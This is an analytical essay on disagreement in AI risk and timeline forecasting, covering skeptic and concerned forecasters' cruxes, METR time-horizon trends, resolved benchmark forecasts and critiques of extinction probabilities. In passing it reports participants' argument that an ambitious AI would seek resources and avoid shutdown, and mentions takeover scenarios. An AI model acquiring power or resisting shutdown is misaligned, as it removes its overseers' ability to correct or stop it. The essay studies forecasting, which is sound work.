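The first crux in the table did the most to bring opponents together. It asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading systems had all three abilities. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, some version of this question was the best available. The researchers gave the skeptic and the concerned participant in the median pair the aliases Blake and Yael.

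| | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these by the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22.2%. The gap they should expect once the answer is known is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 percentage points,

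which is about one point, or 4.5%, less than the present gap.

Rosenberg and colleagues report a larger reduction, of 5.35%, and an expected gap of 21.48 points, but the two figures belong to different scales. The researchers measure disagreement by, in effect, multiplying the gap by the logarithm of the ratio between the two people's odds, so that changes among tiny probabilities still count. On that scale, the forecasts in the table give a reduction of about 5.3%. The 21.48 seems to come from taking 5.35% off 22.7 points, but the 5.35% doesn't apply to a gap measured in points. The correction is small, and about 95% of the disagreement would remain on either scale.

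Blake's forecast hardly changes whatever the evaluators find, so almost any change in the gap comes from Yael. If the evaluators find the abilities, the two forecasts move further apart. They move closer only if the evaluators haven't found the abilities by 2030 and Yael's forecast falls. The expected gap depends on whose probability of the finding we use. It stays at 22.7 points if we use Yael's 31.5%, because Yael's present forecast is already the average of the two that might follow. It falls to 20.9 points if we use Blake's 15%. The predicted convergence therefore depends on giving some weight to Blake's lower probability.

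Most skeptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median skeptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance of occurring. Some concerned participants thought the finding would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

### Whose change of mind would count?

For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics would learn most from superforecasters raising their estimates of the risk, and concerned participants from alignment researchers halving theirs. But if alignment researchers did halve their estimates, the median skeptic's estimate would not change at all. One skeptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if their arguments weren't convincing now,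 their change of mind might not be either.

The answer to such a question can move people's forecasts further apart. Riley, a concerned participant who put the probability of catastrophe at 30%, would drop to 15% if the alignment researchers became less worried and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic who put it at one in a billion, would stay there either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so Riley would most likely move further from Claire.

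Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of convincing new evidence. Participants probably didn't mean that they would copy their peers. Aumann's reasoning also treats another person's probability as evidence, but each group applied it mostly to its own side. The concerned group was slightly less distrustful, since it would give some weight to superforecasters.

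### A longer horizon and a wider definition

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both expected that by 2100 there would be "powerful AI", which outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The skeptics' median was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. The researchers also asked about a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

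| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%. (The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.) On these figures, the dispute seems to be about timing. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The skeptics' median was 2450, though three of them said never.

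But the wider definition accounts for much of the agreement. Even without a longer time horizon, the concerned group's figure for the period before 2100 is less than five times the skeptics', compared with 167 times for an existential catastrophe. The two groups were also thinking of different disasters. For the period before 2100, the skeptics' medians add up to 0.06% for the three kinds of extinction in the survey and 6.5% for outcomes in which people survive but are miserable. The concerned group's medians add up to 15.5% for extinction and 3% for misery. A skeptic who fears a worldwide surveillance state and a concerned participant who fears extinction can therefore give similar totals while disagreeing about which disaster is more likely.

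How catastrophe is defined matters, but it doesn't fully explain the dispute. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project objected that extinction was too narrow a test, and estimated that it was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. But the two groups still disagreed when asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Their median forecasts were 32% and 1%.

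Skeptics expected powerful AI by 2100, but they also expected humans to stay in charge for centuries more. Some explained this by arguing that the last few percent of tasks would be hard for AI, as they had been for self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. The skeptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI and then not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

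The groups also disagreed about what goals such an AI would have. Concerned participants argued that almost any ambitious goal would give a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and that humans would be in the way. Skeptics replied that few of the countless goals an AI could have require killing everyone. Blake compared doing so to hunting down every cockroach on Earth and doubted that anyone would go to the trouble.

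### Two starting points

The groups' arguments rested on different reference classes. The skeptics started from how slowly the world usually changes. New technologies take decades to spread, and people have often predicted disasters that never came, such as the computer failures that many expected at the start of 2000. The concerned group started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives. When humans reached new continents, many large mammals there died out, and on this view people should expect similar harm from a much more capable AI.

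Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For the skeptics it was that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within a lifetime, while for the concerned group it was that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves. Each side also recognized a weakness in its own approach. Skeptics granted that no past case fits AI perfectly, and concerned participants knew that convincing theories about the future have often failed.

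New facts about a reference class could still change the forecast of someone who had already accepted that class. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species to extinction was less bleak than they had thought. But nobody had a similar fact to show which of the two classes was the right one.

### Steps to disaster, or conditions for survival

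Many skeptics thought extinction would require a long series of events. Someone has to build a superhuman AI, it has to acquire dangerous goals, people have to fail to notice or stop it, and it has to be able to kill everyone. If there are five such steps, each with a 30% chance, the probability of disaster is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Many concerned participants instead listed what humanity would have to do to survive, such as solving alignment and getting rival companies to cooperate. If there are four such conditions, each with an 80% chance of being met, the probability of meeting them all is 0.8⁴, or 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of disaster.

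A participant called Teshi named these styles of reasoning "default-success", in which every future that departs from the chain counts as safe, and "default-failure", in which every such future counts as a disaster. The arithmetic is correct in both, and none of the individual probabilities seems extreme, yet the results differ by a factor of nearly 250.

Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities is misleading when the steps are related, because each probability should assume that the earlier steps have already happened. If AI has acquired dangerous goals and nobody has noticed, the later steps are probably more likely too. If the first step has a 30% chance and each of the other four has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the answer is 12%, compared with 0.24% if all five steps are given 30%. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. And people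 can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps, if they are reluctant to call any step nearly certain.

The second calculation has corresponding faults. A world that solves alignment is probably a competent one, and so more likely to meet the other conditions. If the first condition has an 80% chance and each later one has a 95% chance given the earlier successes, the probability of disaster falls from 59% to 31%. The calculation also assumes that missing any one condition is fatal. If the four conditions are instead independent safeguards, each with an 80% chance of success, and any one is enough to prevent disaster, all four must fail for disaster to occur. The probability of that is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

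This framing can change one person's answer as well as divide a group. One skeptic initially put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%. After working through questions by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that break the risk into steps, the skeptic got about a hundredth of that figure. The skeptic then settled on 0.1%, which suggests limited trust in the calculation. A forecaster can check for this problem by calculating both the chance of disaster and the chance of survival step by step. If both calculations describe the same future, the two results should add up to 100%. If they don't, the forecaster has left out some futures or misjudged how the steps depend on each other.

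### Why did so few people move?

Opponents in other fields seldom convert each other either. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, most of them in psychology and economics. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theories, though many came away with a better understanding of the problem. All the projects had finished or nearly finished, so the sample probably leaves out collaborations that went less well. But these scholars could design a study together and look at the results, and one team learned that its own choice of analysis was partly responsible for the conflict with a rival model. The participants in 2023 could not run an experiment to test forecasts about the year 2100.

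Different priors and a lack of new evidence could therefore explain most of the deadlock. To move from the skeptics' final median to the concerned group's, a person would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208. Many of the arguments were years old, and the skeptics had already seen some of them in the tournament, so hearing them again could hardly have moved them that far. If this explanation is right, nobody reasoned badly, and another eight weeks of discussion would have achieved just as little.

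Participants' distrust of each other's reasoning, along with their priors, helps explain why learning the other side's forecasts had so little effect. If participants had thought their opponents reasoned as well as they did, a forecast 200 times higher or lower than their own should have made them wonder what they had missed. One skeptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher, but few others did the same. Participants' answers about whose change of mind would matter are direct evidence of distrust. This distrust may itself come from their priors, since people tend to doubt the judgment of someone whose conclusion seems absurd.

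The tournament's organizers also suspected confirmation-seeking, in which people look for reasons to keep the view they already hold. On a question about 2100, no result is available to correct them. Rosenberg and colleagues likewise mention motivated reasoning and social incentives as possibilities. These influences are plausible, particularly for people whose friends and colleagues share their opinion, but neither project measured them. Someone who defends an opinion out of loyalty can behave in a debate just like someone who reasons carefully from an unusual prior. Confirmation-seeking is the least supported of the three explanations, because priors and distrust can account for the lack of movement and there is direct evidence for both.

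The cruxes may eventually provide a partial test. Most of them resolve by the end of 2030, and the participants recorded in 2023 how each result would change their forecasts. If METR finds the three abilities and skeptics who said they would go to 1% stay at 0.1%, a low prior won't explain it, because their stated forecasts already took that prior into account. However, they might have learned something reassuring in the meantime. One early sign suggests that participants weren't just being stubborn. Concerned participants had often said that particular AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, yet within weeks three of them had lowered theirs because governments were starting to take notice.

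## Why do AI timeline forecasts differ by decades, and what do resolved questions show?

The skeptics and the concerned participants agreed that powerful AI would probably exist by 2100. People who forecast when it will arrive have more evidence than those who forecast a catastrophe, because researchers have measured the abilities of AI systems for years, and some forecasts of those abilities can already be checked. Yet forecasts published in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Most of the forecasters accept the same measurements but disagree about how much these reveal about the date.

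### What each date refers to

The most distant dates come from the panel of AI specialists that Murphy and colleagues described. In April and May 2026, the panelists and a group of superforecasters estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the superforecasters both gave the panel an 80% chance of agreeing. If the panel does agree, the median expert expects that to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year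 is 2047.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier argued for retiring the term "outside view". The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. It forecasts several milestones:

- An *automated coder* exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.
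- A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. In one, "weakly general AI" means a single system that can pass a basic Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. In the other, the "first general AI system" must pass a much harder Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, write programs and get a robot to assemble a model car.

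| Forecast | Milestone | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Not clearly stated | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (his colleague Eli Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
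| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | None | October 2032 |

The panel's condition makes the gap between the forecasts look smaller than it is, while the AI Futures Project's makes it look larger. The panel's median of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Counting that chance, the probability by 2050 is 40%, and it reaches 50% around 2057. (This treats the panel's medians as one person's forecast and draws a straight line between 2050 and 2065.) The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody slows AI development down. If someone gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance by the end of 2027 on that assumption, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown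 long enough to prevent it, their overall probability is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%.

A milestone's definition can shift its forecast date by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in AI Impacts' latest survey of AI researchers, the forecasts for full automation of tasks and of occupations were still 56 years apart. But definitions don't explain why the AI Futures Project's forecasts are so much earlier than the panel's. Matching top experts at virtually everything is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional at most tasks, so it should happen later. The AI Futures Project nevertheless gives the harder milestone at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of the easier one by 2039. The panel's requirements about cost, commercial availability and majority agreement might add a few years, but hardly decades.

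### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Early forecasters had no direct measure of AI progress to extend, so they often extrapolated computing power. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it might take to train a transformative AI, using comparisons with human brains and evolution known as *biological anchors*. She then asked when someone could afford that much computation. Epoch AI later built a similar model that replaced the biological anchors with measured relationships between computation and performance. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the model's default median as 2036, though Epoch did not present that date as its staff's overall view.

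The most influential measure today is METR's *time horizon*. METR times people with relevant skills on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. If a system succeeds at 90% of ten-minute tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 10% of week-long tasks, its 50% horizon is four hours. The four hours are how long people take, and the system may take minutes.

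METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives three doubling times for this measure, depending on where the fit begins. The next table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 12 hours to 2,000 hours at each rate, an increase of about 7.4 doublings. Twelve hours is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and 2,000 hours is about a year of full-time work.

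| Fit begins in | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 2,000 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 1.8 years | Late 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 years | Autumn 2028 |
| 2019 | 196 days | 4.0 years | Early 2030 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and nearly all of the 7.4 doublings lie above that.

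The starting year of the fit works like a prior. Someone who starts in 2024 believes that something lasting changed around then, such as how companies train their models, and that earlier years no longer matter. Someone who starts in 2019 suspects that the recent speed-up is a fast stretch in an older trend. The same data support both views, and choosing between them is like choosing whether to count years from 1945 or from the beginnings of farming. Benjamin Todd, a writer on the expert panel, faced this choice in early 2025. Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the two trends, and progress then followed the faster one.

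More data can settle this kind of disagreement quickly. Over a year, a horizon that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold, while one that doubles every 196 days grows less than fourfold. Even rough measurements would show the difference, provided METR has tasks long enough to measure the longer horizons.

A straight trend is also an assumption, because a few years of measurements can also fit a curve that steepens or flattens. If the first doubling took 89 days and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in about 1.3 years and become infinite after 2.4. If each took 10% longer than the one before, it would reach 2,000 hours in 2.5 years. People who expect AI to speed up AI research favor a curve that steepens, and those who expect money or data to run short favor one that flattens.

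### What a year-long horizon would leave open

Forecasters would still disagree if METR announced a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, because a system that fails half the time is of little use for work that nobody can check. Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching 2,000 hours at 80% would take another 2.3, 3.3 or 5.0 years at the same three doubling times.

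Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, either. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, the AI Futures Project considered this uncertainty a huge weakness of forecasts based on time horizons and doubted that any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. Another of the group's forecasters attributes part of the disagreement with Kokotajlo over when an automated coder will arrive to "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents is leading. The two used the same model and data, but their forecasts in April were two years apart, partly for reasons they couldn't put into the model.

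The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will have a 50% horizon of years to decades, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

AI time horizons are much shorter when measured on real work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how often their own AI systems complete tasks that staff give them. He finds an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear or impossible assignments, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using generally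 skilled programmers, and a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times as long.

A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the milestones, by about 15 months at 89 days per doubling. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. But staff may hand over harder work as the systems improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. Five months is also a short record, and a forecaster who fits a trend to it is choosing a window too.

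### New evidence that few people can inspect

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts had barely changed since the spring. Kokotajlo noted that three ways of predicting when the automated coder would arrive gave nearly the same date. One used time horizons, another company revenue, and the third how much AI speeds up programmers' work. This agreement gave him some confidence because he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. According to a note in the same update, the forecasters might still have favored inputs that fitted their existing views.

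They changed their minds within three months, mainly because of an 11-week study that METR researchers did at Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

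Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their model, so they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All these methods rely on the same recent acceleration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

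By Bayes' rule, someone who had given a speedup of that size a 4% chance would need METR's evidence to have a likelihood ratio of 24 to reach 50%. If METR were ten times as likely to report such a figure when the figure was right as when it was wrong, this person should end at 29%. People who had expected a speedup all along needed much weaker evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought many people were only making updates they should have made months earlier. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, while Mowshowitz still gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027.

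METR's figure also depends on the period used for comparison. It compares recent progress with the previous year and a half, and METR acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The choice of models matters too. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included.

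People also disagree about what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Progress should slow when budgets stop growing so fast if spending is the cause, but it may speed up further as AI improves if AI is the cause.

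Outsiders can't weigh most of the evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers learn METR's conclusion but have to guess its likelihood ratio, and their guess depends on how much they trust METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who thought the report left out too much. Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

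### Forecasts from 2022 that have resolved

Forecasts made a few years ago show which way people tended to err. Four of the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were about AI systems' results on tests or in competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities participants had given to the actual outcomes.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
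|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. How strongly this favors the experts depends on whether the four results count as separate pieces of evidence. If they do, the four ratios multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But all four results followed from the rapid improvement of large language models, so they are linked, like the ten towns that flood or stay dry together. If they amount to a single result, the ratio is only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

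Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and members of neither group beat simple trend rules. The experts were more optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, which made them less accurate than the superforecasters on those questions. People who work on a technology may generally expect more of it, which helped the experts on the AI questions but hurt them on the climate ones. Someone who saw only the AI results might mistake this optimism for insight.

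### Newer forecasts, and where they missed

The expert panel has since made the same kind of mistake. In late 2025, its median member expected the best AI system to score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, and that the new model solved five while earlier models had solved three between them. A system with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

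Mathematics was the biggest surprise. Todd, who describes himself as more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI systems reached 94% by September 2026. In AI Impacts' late-2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, around 2054. The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel was more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate it.

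In the spring survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview came within 20 minutes of that forecast while the survey was still open. The same experts gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile with a steady trend. Rising from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December requires doubling about every seven months, close to the slowest of METR's three rates, but then reaching eight hours during 2030 requires doubling only every two and a half to three years. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or doubted that METR would be able to measure such long tasks. They may also have answered the two questions separately, in which case the 2030 answer is weak evidence of what they believe.

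Other predictions were more accurate. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But the panel's baseline of 2% should have been about 4.1%. If the figures are comparable, forecasters expected use to double and it grew by about 40%, so they started from too low a figure and overestimated growth. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters also predicted no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

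A public disagreement about when AI would match the best human forecasters has also largely been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, by November 2026 specialized AI forecasters equaled or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions but were probably still behind on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Cowen was therefore right about traditional questions, which are the easiest for organizers to score.

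### What the misses imply about timelines

One reading is that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI progress, so their dates for AGI are probably too late as well. Todd, who favors this view, found that leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed of *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers had considered extreme. This reading fits the record of benchmarks and revenue well.

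Skeptics reply that benchmarks were always the easiest part, because companies can train their models on tasks that a computer can grade. Scores therefore rise faster than usefulness on work without clear answers. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, made this point about an earlier assessment that had put overall progress at 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Benchmark scores and data center construction accounted for most of that figure, while the speedup that AI gave to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A defender of the scenario pointed out that revenue had since overtaken the prediction, and that customers pay only for what they find useful.

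Both sides can explain the same record. If benchmark scores rise quickly while the economy barely changes, one person may conclude that the economic effects are about to arrive, and another may conclude that benchmarks predict them poorly. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, also reported significant disagreement about what measurements of AI's research ability imply. The misses are good evidence against forecasts that assumed benchmark progress would slow soon, but weaker evidence against someone who expected the progress and thinks AGI requires abilities that benchmarks don't test.

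Forecasters seem to be converging on some broader questions. In 2025 and again in 2026, the panel estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months because the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much. Discussion had narrowed the dispute over catastrophe much less. The results that superforecasters had underestimated gave them a good reason to raise their estimates, though they may simply have followed the experts' opinions.

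### What they imply about catastrophe

Faster progress is much less direct evidence about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Skeptics in the 2023 project put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90% and the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12%. If they became certain that powerful AI would arrive, but thought it no more dangerous than before, their estimate of catastrophe would rise only to 0.13%. The same change would take the concerned group from 20% to about 23%. Almost all of the disagreement is about what happens once powerful AI exists, which benchmark scores don't measure.

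A skeptic can accept an earlier date without expecting a catastrophe, but an earlier date could still make the outcome worse by leaving less time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues reach this conclusion because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher by 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones calls such short-term fears an outlier even among people who worry about AI.

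Individual participants' accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risk, although the experts as a group gave more probability than the superforecasters to both AI progress and extinction. This is weak evidence against dismissing the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction because of their misses. The evidence is weak because 38 short-range questions, few of them about AI, are a poor test of anyone's judgment about 2100.

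The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does affirm it, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

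## Is a single probability useful when no data can check it?

Even after the 2030 questions resolve, nobody will be able to check whether 0.12% or 20% was the better estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Governments have to make decisions about AI anyway, and people disagree about whether such numbers should influence those decisions at all.

### The case against

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates. They point out that if two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence before doing anything. A bettor can take or leave a tip on a horse race, but a government that stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download owes those companies an explanation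 that reasonable people could accept. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter only with past cases, a theory, or a good record. They don't object to forecasting as research or as a guide for private decisions.

Car insurers can use past cases to estimate a driver's risk. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers they count, but that is accurate enough to set a premium. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone estimate whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that every forecast involves some choice of reference class, so extinction forecasts differ from car insurance only in degree. But they think the difference is large enough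 to make the extinction estimates useless for policy.

A theory can support a probability well even when there are no past cases, as it does for asteroids. No one has seen an asteroid impact that threatened civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones occur. Physics and data from nuclear tests show roughly how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI. Comparisons with the human brain, like Cotra's biological anchors, rest on much weaker assumptions and leave out whether people could control the resulting AI.

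Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on a forecaster's record to judge such a probability. They say that skill at predicting elections is no reason to believe someone about aliens, and that scores hardly penalize people who overestimate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. By Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

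Those totals are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those have probabilities that low, so a tournament of only such questions could be a hundred times shorter. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they call this kind of error undetectable. But nobody has 1,000 resolved questions that resemble extinction from AI, so the argument about track records rests mostly on the lack of similar cases.

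They also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. That view of the burden of proof is reasonable, but it doesn't help determine whether the estimates are too high or too low.

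Scoring rules may raise estimates too. Suppose a forecaster can't decide between 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%, and gives each equal weight. Scoring rules reward the average, 3.4%, although Narayanan and Kapoor think the middle value may be closer to what the forecaster really believes. But the average is the right figure for deciding whether to buy insurance, because a one-third chance that the risk is 10% is a good reason to buy it.

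One reader objected that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how anyone could know that a policy would raise it.

### The case for stating a number

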